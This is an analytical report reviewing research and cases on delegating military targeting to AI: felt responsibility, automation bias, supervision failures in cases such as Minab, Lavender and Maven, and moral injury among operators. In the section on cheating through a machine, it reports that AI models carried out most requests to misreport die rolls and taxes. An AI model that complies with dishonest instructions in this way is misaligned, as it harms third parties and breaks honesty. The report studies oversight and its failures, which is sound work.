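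These results do not necessarily conflict with those of Faas and colleagues, even though the cadets felt less responsible while still free to attack or hold fire. Everyone in the delivery task worked with the same kind of system, and only the number of options varied, whereas the cadets' task compared having an adviser with having none. Advice may lower felt responsibility somewhat even when people can ignore it, and restricting their options may make little further difference until only one is left.

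Older studies of automation in tasks with no moral element fit this account. In a flight simulator experiment that Salatino and colleagues describe, people's sense of agency fell as automation increased. In a test of computer-assisted pointing and clicking, people kept their sense of control until the assistance passed a certain level.

The cadets knew something about the laws of war, which makes them a better guide to military operators than online volunteers. But the people at risk in the 2023 version were soldiers on the cadets' own side, shown only as grey squares. A cadet might think differently about enemy civilians seen on video.

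### Cheating through a machine

People may also ask a machine to do things that they would be reluctant to do themselves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested this with a task in which participants saw ten die rolls and earned one US cent for each point reported. Anyone could earn more by reporting higher numbers than they had seen. In one study of 597 people, some participants reported the rolls themselves and the others had to delegate the reports to a machine. In another, with 801 people, most participants could choose whether to delegate. The two studies gave very similar results:

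| Method of reporting | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| No machine | Reported each roll | About 95% |
| Machine following rules | Stated what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Machine learning from examples | Picked one of three sets of example reports | About 50% |
| Machine pursuing a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

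Honesty fell as the instructions became vaguer. Participants who cheated by giving the machine rules had to write something like "if the die shows 2, report 6", whereas those using the dial could ask for profit without specifying which rolls to misreport.

The 15 per cent figure probably exaggerates the effect. The dial had seven settings, and Köbis and colleagues counted only one as honest, so someone who turned it at random would have been classed as honest about 14 per cent of the time. But the main results held when they analysed the reported numbers instead of sorting people into categories.

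The vagueness of the instruction seems to have mattered more than whether the agent was a machine. When 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and machine agents, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between the two kinds of agent. In a similar experiment on tax reporting, people asked machines to declare 83 per cent of their income and humans to declare 85 per cent.

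Human agents carried out about 25 to 40 per cent of requests to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money, while AI models carried out about 60 per cent in the tax task and 95 per cent in the die-roll task. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, so current models may refuse more or less often.

Vague instructions to machines raise a similar problem in the use of force. A commander who tells software to destroy fuel supplies in a district has not said which fuel tanks to hit or how close people may be to them, and may find that easier than approving each strike. The comparison is only suggestive, because the participants studied by Köbis and colleagues were cheating for small sums. Köbis and colleagues also measured moral emotions in all four of their studies and found no clear pattern, so they did not show that vague instructions work by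 easing people's consciences.

*Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI* offers some evidence that people may act less generously when they can share responsibility with a machine. Its participants decided how much money to give another person and could involve an AI in the decision. Those who involved it gave less, and those who thought the AI bore more responsibility were more likely to involve it. The lower giving doesn't seem to be due to selfish people choosing the AI, because people with generous inclinations used it more often. But some participants may have first decided to give less and then involved the AI as an excuse.

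Delegation can improve behaviour. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports this effect in a game in which everyone risks a loss unless the group contributes enough. People also delegated selfishly before they had AI. In an older experiment that the paper cites, people who delegated a decision about giving money away tended to pick the human agents who would give least.

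### From parcel drones to armed drones

In most of these experiments nobody got hurt. A parcel drone crashed on video, a player lost points, or someone gained a few cents dishonestly. Like the shock experiments, they provide little evidence of how strongly an operator would feel responsible for a death.

Apart from the cadets, the participants had no military training either. Caspar and colleagues got mixed results from Belgian cadets and privates, which suggests that training could matter in ways that are hard to predict.

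Unlike the volunteers who oversaw the delivery drone, an officer using targeting software has a commander, who may have chosen the software, set its rules and made it clear that the officer should trust it. The low ratings among people who passed on orders suggest that such a commander would further reduce the officer's felt responsibility. But the military may also have told the officer in advance that they will answer for every approval, which no experimenter told the volunteers.

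The difference between having one option and having two is more likely to carry over to armed drones, because it depends mainly on whether a person can later think "I could have done something else". Operators can think this about a strike as easily as volunteers can about a parcel. Volunteers with two options had at most seven seconds to choose and still felt about as responsible as those with six options. An officer who approves targets in a hurry may therefore not feel detached from the results, although the volunteers made ten decisions and the officer might make dozens in a shift.

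### How onlookers assign blame

Operators may judge themselves quite differently from how other people judge them. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) studied onlookers' judgements by giving British and American volunteers short stories about an AI system that hacks bank accounts and asking them to rate, from 0 to 100, how much blame each party deserved.

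Volunteers who read a story in which a user's AI hacked to make money mainly blamed whichever of the two had decided on the hacking. When the user told the AI to hack, the user received 87 points of blame on average and the AI 47. When the user only asked it to make money and the AI chose to hack, the user received 50 and the AI 74. The ratings hardly changed when the AI also chose the goal.

They also blamed humans more than machines in the same role. In a version where the AI ordered a person to hack the accounts, the AI received 57 points and the person about 87, roughly as much blame as a human who gave the order.

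When the story also described a developer who had skipped safety tests, volunteers blamed the user less, even though the new story said that the user had left the system unsupervised. They blamed the AI about as much as before. In another version, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The user who had only asked for money then received 28 points instead of 50 for doing the same thing. An operator might similarly get less blame if the public learned how many programs and companies had contributed to a strike.

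None of these stories included a supervisor who approved an action the AI had proposed, so they apply only indirectly to strikes. An officer who approved a strike this way might feel like the volunteers whose delivery drone had one option left. But if the public believed the officer had ordered the attack, it might judge the officer as harshly as the user who ordered the hacking. *Who is controlling whom?* warns that people who keep the final say over security AI could become "moral scapegoats" for its mistakes. Other writers use the term "moral crumple zone" for this position, in which a person takes the blame for a system they barely controlled.

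Conversely, an operator might still feel responsible after an inquiry clears them on the grounds that nothing they could have done would have saved the victims. The volunteers with several options could not have saved their delivery drone, but they still felt more responsible for the crash than those given no choice.

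## Whether supervisors catch the machine's mistakes

An officer who approves a strike on the wrong building may take the blame for missing the machine's mistake. Whether that is fair depends partly on how often people in the officer's position catch such mistakes. Researchers have tested this with civilians and cadets in simulated tasks, and investigators and reporters have examined a few real attacks in which automation may have played a part.

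Overreliance, which many researchers call automation bias, means accepting a machine's output when one's own judgement or other evidence should have prevailed. It can lead to an error of commission, in which someone acts on bad advice, or an error of omission, in which someone fails to act because the machine raised no alarm.

People can also reject good advice from a machine, a tendency researchers call algorithm aversion. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

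### Random advice about whether to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which people played drone operators with a robot partner whose advice was random. In each of 12 rounds, the participant saw eight grey images for 650 milliseconds each, four marked with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to identify it from memory as enemy or civilian. The robot agreed or disagreed, and the participant could change the answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The researchers had warned participants that mistakes could kill children, and the robot had told them that it could be wrong.

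In the first experiment, with 135 people, participants reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases where the robot disagreed. Their accuracy fell from 72.1 per cent before they heard its advice to 53.8 per cent after it disagreed. The effect was stronger in the second experiment, with 423 people online. Participants reversed their identification in 67.3 per cent of such cases, and their accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent, which is worse than guessing.

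The loss of accuracy across the whole task was smaller, because the robot disagreed in only half the rounds and people almost always kept their answer when it agreed. In the first experiment, accuracy over all rounds would have fallen from about 72 to about 63 per cent.

The robot's agreement was as meaningless as its disagreement, but it made participants about 16 percentage points more confident. The robot's appearance made little difference, so targeting software does not need a face or a voice to have this influence. In the second experiment, people reversed themselves 68 per cent of the time when an animated humanoid disagreed and 65 per cent of the time when a plain machine disagreed through a text box.

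Participants were less willing to change their minds after first identifying civilians than after first identifying enemies. This is mildly reassuring, since changing from "civilian" to "enemy" is more dangerous than the reverse.

Participants had some reason to defer to the robot. They had only a hazy memory of a symbol that had appeared for less than a second, and in the second experiment they rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. They also never found out who had been right, so they could not discover that its advice was worthless. Holbrook and colleagues say that the task does not resemble real military targeting. The experiments show how readily people defer when they cannot check the advice, but they cannot be used to estimate how often a trained officer would defer.

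### Cadets who ignored the labels

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, describes 2024 experiments in which Australian officer cadets played a gunner protecting colleagues on patrol. They could see the evidence for themselves in clips lasting about 20 seconds, in which a person appeared and produced either a weapon or a harmless object (a camera or a phone). The cadets clicked to shoot or let the clip run. Some clips carried labels like those that software puts on objects in a video, and the researchers made some of these labels wrong.

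The labels had no statistically significant effect on whether cadets made the right decision. The first group of 54 cadets watched clear clips and decided correctly 78.6 per cent of the time with correct labels, 78.2 per cent with no labels and 75.9 per cent with incorrect ones. The researchers suspected that the clips were too easy, so they blurred them for a second group of 27. That group did slightly better with incorrect labels (72.2 per cent) than with correct ones (69.4 per cent), probably by chance.

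The cadets ignored the labels but still made many mistakes. The camera had an unusual shape, and many cadets mistook it for a weapon. For the clear clips, the researchers' model estimated about a 94 per cent chance of a correct decision when a person in military clothing carried a rifle, but 32 per cent when the same person carried the camera. Correct labels could have prevented many of these mistaken shootings, but they made no measurable difference. However, the model estimated a single effect of labels across weapons and harmless objects, so it could have missed a benefit limited to the camera.

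The study was also too small to rule out fairly large effects. In the blurred clips with the camera or rifle, the modelled chance of a correct decision was 87 per cent with an incorrect label and 70 per cent with no label, but even this 17-point difference was not statistically significant.

The cadets' accounts suggest that the labels mattered somewhat. They said the labels had affected their decision negatively 45 per cent of the time after blurred clips with incorrect labels, compared with 34 per cent after clear clips. Many also said they stopped trusting the labels once they noticed a mistake. Such distrust would protect a supervisor from later errors, but it could lead the supervisor to ignore a correct warning that a building is a hospital.

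### Identifying aircraft

A much larger experiment tested who is most likely to defer. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. Participants learned to tell the planes apart by their wings and tails, then had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

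People who knew a little about AI changed their answers most often. Their estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that people with a little knowledge know enough to be impressed by AI but not enough to recognise its limits. The estimate for the most expert group is uncertain because very few people had much expertise, and only 25 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

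These figures are not error rates, because they measure how much people relied on the advice, whether it was right or wrong. People also switched more when the aircraft was harder to identify, and less when they had done well in the practice rounds.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. Across all rounds, including those where the AI's advice was right, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. In the rounds where the advice was wrong, the figures were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent after adjusting for other differences.

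Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45 per cent of the time, which would make excessive distrust far more common than excessive trust. That figure is probably too high, because it seems to count as rejections cases in which a cadet kept a correct answer that the AI had confirmed. The 236 cadets each had five easy rounds, and AI advice should have appeared in four-ninths of these, or about 524. The analysis includes 516, so it seems to cover nearly every easy round with AI advice, including those in which the cadet and the AI had agreed from the start.

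The lower rate of overreliance among cadets is encouraging, but military training may not have caused it. The cadets identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly during practice, against 52 per cent for the civilians. The researchers adjusted for this difference but could not adjust for the three years between the surveys, when ChatGPT and similar tools made people much more familiar with AI's mistakes.

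The cadets also changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when the researchers told them that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, compared with 4.6 per cent when they were told it was still in testing. The "tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other one, since the researchers had randomised whether its advice was right. The cadets' extra trust, which Kahn and colleagues regard as well calibrated, was therefore based on the description of the adviser. Officers might also trust a system more if their commanders assure them that it works well.

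### Why people defer in some tasks and not others

Participants deferred to random advice most of the time in one set of experiments, seldom followed wrong advice in another, and seemed to ignore it in a third. The biggest difference is probably whether participants could check the answer. Holbrook's participants had only a memory to rely on. In the easy rounds of the aircraft task, people could see the distinguishing features and had learned what to look for. The Australian cadets could watch the person's hands and movements.

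Time matters too, but only if supervisors have information to check. Holbrook's participants could look at the final image for as long as they liked, but the symbol was no longer visible. The Australian cadets had up to 20 seconds, and some found the clips too slow. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest that the cadets might have relied more on the labels if they had been in a hurry. An officer who has ten minutes to review a target but sees only the software's summary of it may be in a similar position to Holbrook's participants.

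People who are confident in their own answer seem less likely to give in to bad advice. In Holbrook's first experiment, people who kept their answer had initially rated their confidence at 66 out of 100 on average, compared with 49 for those who changed it. But confidence is only useful if it is justified. The Australian cadets remained confident even when they were wrong, and confidence would not have helped the person with the camera.

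Supervisors' knowledge of the system also matters. The Australians caught the software making obvious mistakes, whereas Holbrook's participants never received feedback. Real targeting software may be harder to supervise because it is usually right, and someone who has approved 200 sound proposals in a row has little reason to expect a mistake in the next one. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more overreliance errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

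In all these experiments, participants formed an opinion or saw the evidence themselves before they could act on the machine's advice. Supervisors of targeting software often see its conclusion first, so they may catch fewer mistakes than the experiments suggest. But they might also be more careful because the deaths would be real.

None of these studies tested errors of omission properly. In the aircraft task, for example, people could change their answer only after receiving advice. A supervisor who watches for the software's alerts could miss a family entering a building if no alert appears, and the experiments don't estimate how often this would happen.

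### How many errors get through

Even a supervisor who catches most mistakes can let many through if the software proposes enough targets. Suppose the software proposes 1,000 targets, 10 per cent of them are wrong, and supervisors miss half of the wrong ones. The supervisors would then approve 1,000 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 50 wrong targets.

The catch rates below and the 10 per cent error rate are illustrative. Nobody has published measurements of either for a targeting system in combat. The table assumes that supervisors approve all 900 correct proposals.

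| Wrong targets caught | Wrong targets approved | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 80% | 20 | 2.2% |
| 50% | 50 | 5.3% |
| 20% | 80 | 8.2% |
| None | 100 | 10% |

A high refusal rate is poor evidence of careful supervision unless somebody checks which proposals the supervisor refused. If 100 of 1,000 proposals were wrong, a supervisor who refused half of them at random would stop about 50 of the wrong ones, but would also refuse about 450 correct ones. Of the 500 approved, about 10 per cent would still be wrong.

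More accurate software can also lead to more mistaken attacks if it proposes many more targets. Suppose human analysts proposed 100 targets, 10 per cent of them wrong, and reviewers caught half of the mistakes. Five wrong targets would be attacked. If software proposes 1,000 targets, with only 5 per cent wrong, and reviewers still catch half of the mistakes, 25 wrong targets will be attacked, five times as many as before, even though the error rate has halved.

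Reviewers would probably have trouble catching the same share of mistakes with ten times as many targets. At 20 seconds each, one person could review 1,000 proposals in about five and a half hours. At ten minutes each, the work would take 167 hours, or about 21 people each working an eight-hour shift. Armies adopt these systems partly to need fewer people. According to Kahn and colleagues, an American unit of 20 people using the Maven Smart System matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war.

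Adding a second reviewer helps only if the two miss different mistakes. Suppose each catches half of the wrong targets. If they do so independently, 25 of every 100 wrong targets get past both. If both read the same outdated file, the second reviewer may catch nothing that the first missed, leaving 50 to get through.

### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot is an American air defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles and can fire at them automatically. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 in separate incidents, killing three airmen on their own side.

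Horowitz and Kahn attribute the two accidents partly to failures in the system's automated tracking and its equipment for telling friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. They also blame the units' established practice of favouring the automated settings. Operators who follow such a practice may miss an error even if they don't personally tend to trust machines too much.

Both the technology's failures and people's failure to stop the attacks are well documented. It is harder to say how much overreliance was to blame, because the human and machine failures happened together. A better-trained crew might have doubted the identification, but a real missile could have killed them while they checked.

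### Lavender in Gaza

Early reports about Lavender said that Israeli officers had only seconds to review each person it proposed. If so, they could have done little more than confirm that a name was on the list.

Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong. Drawing on a 2024 Washington Post investigation, they argue that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept before a strike. The Israeli military has also denied that it uses AI to identify militants. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and says its analysts must examine each target independently.

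The accounts differ on who made the decisive judgement. If officers approved names in seconds because they trusted the software, they relied on it too much. If commanders knowingly accepted that a certain share of the names would be wrong, the officers may have been following policy, and asking them to be more vigilant would have changed little. Both could be true, since a commander who tolerates more errors has less reason to give reviewers time to find them.

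The existence of Israel's Lavender system is well established, but how carefully people checked its output is still disputed. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without records of how long reviews took, how many names officers rejected and how many of the names they approved were wrong. Israel has not published such records.

### The school in Minab

When missiles hit the girls' school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026, American records still listed it as part of the neighbouring Revolutionary Guards naval base. A wall had gone up between the two sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, cited by Air Force Times. The school also had its own website.

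The outdated data came from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to Futurism's summary of preliminary findings reported in the New York Times. The Decoder describes a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier and written a note about them. The people preparing the strike missed the note, and the computer systems involved did not share information with one another.

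AI's part is less clear. Officials at first blamed the old data, but Bloomberg, citing officials involved in an internal Pentagon review, later reported that too much trust in AI was one of the causes. *Bloomberg* (2026), a summary of that investigation in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, lists it alongside outdated intelligence and satellite images that nobody had updated in time. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) adds staffing cuts, so its headline exaggerates by naming only AI.

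Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). If that is right, AI had a larger part in the strike than officials first suggested. But the Pentagon had not published its review as of late October, and the same article describes AI's role as unresolved. Retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision. Even if he is right, that person may have relied too heavily on the AI.

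A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had deliberately aimed at the school building. Anzalone (2026) reports in *UN Report* that the mission rejected the explanation that missiles meant for the base had hit the school by accident, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime. This does not contradict the reports about old data, because officers can deliberately aim at a building they wrongly believe to be military, and the crime the mission named was an indiscriminate attack.

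More time for the final review might not have prevented the mistake. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target. They needed to compare old and new satellite images, which would have shown the new wall and a separate entrance, or to search for the school online.

Minab differs from Holbrook's experiments, in which participants abandoned their own judgement when a machine disagreed. In Minab, the one person known to have noticed the change had done so years earlier, and nobody has reported that a reviewer suspected the target was a school but deferred to the software. If reviewers relied too much on the software, they did so by not looking for other evidence.

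US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The new checks could help if they use recent images and public information, but if they use the databases that still listed the school as part of a base, they could repeat the same mistake and make reviewers more confident in it.

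### Maven in Somalia and Syria

American forces began using Project Maven, the programme that later produced the Maven Smart System, several years before the war with Iran. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis published in November by the civilian-harm monitor Airwars, examines what happened in Somalia after the military introduced Maven's software at an airbase there in December 2017. The software could pick out people and vehicles in drone video. Shabibi found that civilian harm increased after the software was introduced, and found no evidence that the software had reduced it.

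This is useful evidence against any claim that AI had made strikes in Somalia visibly safer, but much weaker evidence that Maven caused the increase. The military keeps secret how many strikes used the software, so outsiders can't compare strikes with and without it. The Trump administration had also loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia earlier in 2017, which could have increased civilian harm with or without Maven. The software's integration lead, Colin Carroll, described Somalia as "more of a free-for-all" than America's better-known wars.

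Shabibi also describes a case from Syria in which the software's role is clearer. During the 2019 American special forces raid on the compound of the Islamic State's leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that the people watching had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, and helicopters fired on the vehicle, which was carrying three farm workers home from an olive press. Two died, and the third, Barakat, lost his right arm. Maven's role became public only in 2026, in a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review.

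If this account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and a person wrongly judged it to be a threat in the middle of a raid. Measuring how accurately software detects vehicles would not reveal this kind of error. The software can still contribute to it by giving commanders more targets than they have time to understand.

The military may not know which strikes AI influenced. After American strikes in Iraq in February 2024, a senior US official boasted that AI had helped identify the targets. Central Command later said it "did not know" whether AI had been involved, according to Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’*. Even commanders cannot calculate how many of the software's mistakes supervisors catch without a record of what it proposed and what people changed.

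## How delegating each targeting step could change moral injury

Tine Molendijk, a Dutch anthropologist who studies moral injury in soldiers, was asked in Radboud University's *Even with AI-controlled weapons and unmanned drones, warfare remains human work* whether drone operators are more likely to suffer it. She replied, "We don't know yet." There is no direct evidence about supervisors of autonomous weapons, so the experience of drone crews is the best available check on any prediction about them.

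### The argument that delegation protects people

Scharre's remark about moral injury applies to a world in which autonomous weapons bear "the burden of killing", not one in which an officer approves each target. Scharre also had doubts about letting machines bear that burden. Alexander quotes another passage from the same book, in which Scharre insists that "someone should bear the moral burden of war" and asks what sort of people would hand it to machines.

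Cappuccio, Galliott and Alnajjar are also cautious in *A Taste of Armageddon* (2024). They write that autonomous weapons "could in principle" relieve soldiers of killing and so reduce moral injury, then ask whether armies are therefore obliged to use them. In their abstract they leave the question open and weigh the benefit against moral deskilling, the loss of moral judgement through lack of practice. Alexander, however, cites them as believing that armies do have this obligation.

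The philosopher Erich Riesen sets out the protective argument most fully, in the Blog of the APA's *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022). Riesen starts from a principle that another philosopher, Bradley Strawser, had used to defend drones: a state fighting a just war should not expose its soldiers to unnecessary risk of death. Strawser thought the objections to autonomous weapons were strong enough to override this principle. Riesen disagrees, and extends the principle to psychological risk and to "moral risk", the risk of becoming blameworthy. The argument then needs several premises:

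- Making life-and-death decisions in war harms the people who make them.
- With autonomous weapons, fewer people would have to make them.
- Blame for mistakes would move away from young operators, towards commanders, manufacturers, governments and the bodies that set the rules of war.
- It is better to spread blame over many people than to put it all on one.
- No other feasible measure would reduce these risks as much.

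Riesen applies the argument only to weapons that, on average, comply with the laws of war as well as weapons under human control do. Riesen concludes that there are strong moral reasons to keep developing such weapons, though other considerations might outweigh those reasons.

### How the premises fare against the evidence

Killing seems to harm some of the people who do it, as the studies of Vietnam veterans suggested. But among the 74 drone crew members whom Air Force researchers interviewed, witnessing civilian casualties predicted negative reactions, while the number of strikes did not. Colon Rivera and colleagues also found the largest effects for events that involved non-combatants or evoked a sense of responsibility. An operator who no longer has to fire at armed fighters may therefore gain less than the argument assumes. Delegation would help more if it reduced the number of strikes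 that go wrong.

Delegating targeting steps would plausibly reduce the number of people at risk of moral injury, because software lets a small staff do the work of a large one. But the people who remain may each handle far more strikes, which could increase their individual risk.

Riesen defends the premise about spreading blame with a thought experiment. The US military is considering a drone strike on a house that contains three senior terrorists and three civilians. Either one commander decides, or a panel of eleven ethicists, civilians and commanders takes a blind vote. Both would wrongly approve the strike. Riesen prefers the panel because blame, like pain, gets disproportionately worse as one person bears more of it. For example, one person feeling 100 units of pain is worse than 100 people feeling one unit each.

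Suppose, for illustration, that the badness for each person is the square of the amount of blame they bear. A lone commander with 11 units of blame then suffers 11² = 121 units of badness, while eleven panel members with one unit each suffer 11 × 1² = 11 in total.

This result depends on the panel dividing a fixed amount of blame. That may be fair for deserved blame, but people don't seem to divide the feeling of responsibility that way. In one of Caspar's experiments, people's ratings of their own responsibility as commander and as obedient agent added up to more than 120 per cent. If each panel member felt half as responsible as the lone commander, the total would be 11 × 5.5², or about 333, nearly three times the total when one person decides alone.

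Riesen mostly discusses who deserves blame and only hopes that feelings of guilt will shift along with the blame. In a reply to a reader, Riesen calls it a "hunch" that sharing responsibility protects people from PTSD. The 2019 Air Force survey, which linked shared responsibility to PTSD symptoms, gives some reason to doubt this.

### Moral enmeshment

Alexander argues that people who work closely with a lethal machine may not experience its actions as separate from their own. He calls this moral enmeshment. The idea draws on the French philosopher Bruno Latour, who thought that a chimpanzee using a stick to knock down a banana should count as one actor with the stick. Alexander makes a similar point about a Marine with a rifle, who can't control a bullet after firing it but still feels responsible for whomever it hits.

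Alexander also cites soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan who used robots to dispose of bombs. They named the robots and sometimes held funeral-like rituals when one was destroyed. Some asked technicians to repair a damaged robot's original parts so that it would remain the same robot. In rare cases, soldiers endangered themselves to protect one.

These stories are good evidence that soldiers become attached to robots, but weaker evidence that soldiers would feel guilty about what a robot did. Grief for a lost teammate is a different emotion from guilt, and the bomb-disposal robots were saving lives. One study that Alexander quotes suggests that people may feel that a robot they steer is part of themselves, but respond to an autonomous robot much as they would to another person. If so, this kind of enmeshment should weaken as weapons become more autonomous.

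A supervisor could still feel responsible for an autonomous weapon the way a commander feels responsible for subordinates. Caspar's experiment provides some support for this, because participants felt at least as responsible when a robot carried out their order as when a human did. But the robot did exactly what they told it to do, and nobody has run the same experiment with a robot that chose the victim.

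### Moral luck and agent-regret

A common principle in ethics is that people deserve blame only for what they can control. Philosophers use the term moral luck for cases in which people seem rightly open to moral judgement for something that depended partly on chance. The British philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a truck driver who, through no fault of his own, hits and kills a child. The driver will feel something that a bystander who saw the accident will not, because he killed the child. Williams called this feeling agent-regret.

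Other people should tell the driver that he isn't to blame. But David Sussman, another philosopher whom Alexander quotes, thinks the driver should resist excusing himself, and most people would find it disturbing if he shrugged and drove on. The same puzzle arises in war, where soldiers can feel suicidal guilt even about killings that were morally justified or fully excused (MacIntosh 2015).

Alexander expects supervisors of autonomous weapons to feel something similar, and compares them to the owner of a self-driving car that kills a pedestrian while the owner is a passenger. This seems likely for at least some supervisors, though their situation differs from the truck driver's. The feeling should be weaker in a supervisor who had no part in choosing the victim than in the driver, who was at the wheel. But the driver was trying to avoid hurting anyone, while the supervisor used a weapon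 in order to kill and knew that some strikes go wrong. The supervisor chose to accept that risk, so they cannot blame everything that follows on bad luck.

The delivery-drone experiment fits part of this account because volunteers felt responsible for a crash that nobody could have prevented, especially if they could imagine having acted differently.

Agent-regret is moral injury only if it is severe enough to disrupt a person's life. The argument from moral luck explains why a supervisor who did nothing wrong might feel terrible after a strike, but it doesn't show how many supervisors would become unable to function.

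### Responsibility without control

*Why moral injury could be a signature wound of the AI battlefield* (Campbell, 2026) quotes Jesse Kirkpatrick, who studies military ethics at George Mason University, as saying that moral injury might arise from "nominal responsibility without genuine control". He cautioned that whether AI increases moral injury is still an open question. Jai Galliott, who co-wrote *A Taste of Armageddon*, makes a similar point in other work quoted by Alexander. He argues that a system could cause operators moral injury if it prevents them from overseeing an attack in line with their own values.

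Devitt (2022) calls people in this position "cooked apples". They are decent people, unlike "bad apples" who kill civilians deliberately, but the military has placed them where they cannot make good decisions, for example because software pushes them to comply with its assessment. If something goes wrong, the public may blame them anyway. Devitt thinks they could become detached from the work or suffer moral injury.

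The delivery-drone experiment seems to count against this idea, because volunteers with only one option felt less responsible than those with more than one. But the researchers asked about responsibility, and moral injury can also come from helplessness or anger at whoever put a person in an impossible position.

In her inaugural lecture, *Mensenwerk in een geweldsorganisatie*, Molendijk (2026) describes Stephan, a Dutch peacekeeper who felt this way. He served in the Bosnian town of Srebrenica before and during its fall to Serb forces. The peacekeepers were too weak to intervene effectively, and their superiors often forbade them to intervene at all. As they retreated under fire, Stephan and a colleague came across a cart full of people who could not walk. They pulled it for a while, then had to leave it behind.

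Stephan later asked himself whether he felt guilty. He said that people could tell him a thousand times that he couldn't have helped it, but he had been there. He was also angry with the Dutch government and the United Nations, which he said had done nothing for him and his comrades. His situation is only loosely comparable to that of a supervisor at a screen, because he was in mortal danger and surrounded by the people he could not save. But his case is a reason to doubt that people with less control over an event are always better protected from moral injury.

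An institution can also betray its supervisors by giving them a system it knows is faulty. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a report on drone swarms in disaster response, summarises a study of autonomous weapons by Molendijk and two colleagues. According to Longo, operators who doubt that a system's criteria are fair may come to distrust the whole organisation that told them to rely on it. Operators may also feel more in control than they are because they receive so much information, then feel especially powerless when jamming cuts it off. Longo does not estimate how common these risks are.

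How betrayed supervisors feel may depend on why the system failed. Devitt uses the political scientist Neta Crawford's distinction between genuine accidents, harm that results from how a military organises its operations, and harm that commanders foresee and accept. Suppose an officer approves a strike on a family because the software misidentified their house. If nobody could have foreseen the error, the officer may feel agent-regret. If the officer later learns that commanders knew one proposal in ten was wrong and kept quiet, the officer may feel something closer to the betrayal that Shay saw in his patients.

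### Killing without being at risk

In *Drones, Risk, and Moral Injury*, Enemark argues that killing from complete safety may feel wrong even when it is lawful. Soldiers have traditionally felt entitled to kill partly because the enemy could kill them. *Virtues and Rules in War*, which discusses both drones and autonomous weapons, calls this view "contentious but still widely held".

Enemark gives two examples that predate drones. Frank Percy Crozier, a former sniper, wrote in 1937 of his guilt at killing men who were not threatening him at that moment. In 1991, an American pilot compared attacking Iraqis as they fled Kuwait to shooting fish in a barrel. Brandon Bryant, who worked as a sensor operator on American drones, helped kill five men in Afghanistan who were carrying explosives. His crew waited until the men were asleep, and Bryant later called the strike "cowardly murder".

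Delegation would make little difference to the safety of a Reaper crew, who are already out of danger. It could matter more for Ukrainian operators near the front. Moving them to a distant control room would make them much safer, but they could no longer justify killing to themselves as "him or me", which Molendijk says soldiers commonly do.

The crew studies only partly support Enemark's account. Enemark expects crews to find it easier to kill when they are protecting soldiers on the ground. Campo found that missions with friendly troops in danger were among those that produced the most psychological reactions, but some of these reactions were positive, such as pride, so it remains unclear whether protecting troops makes killing easier. Enemark also suggests that long surveillance makes killing harder to live with, but the two interview studies that tested this found no such effect.

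### Surveillance, selection, engagement and assessment

These arguments apply differently to different parts of a strike. In the table below, surveillance covers finding, fixing and tracking a target. The entries on exposures that delegation removes or keeps are based on research on drone crews and crew members' accounts, while the entries on exposures it may add are mostly inferences.

| Delegated step | Exposure it removes | Exposure it keeps | Exposure it may add |
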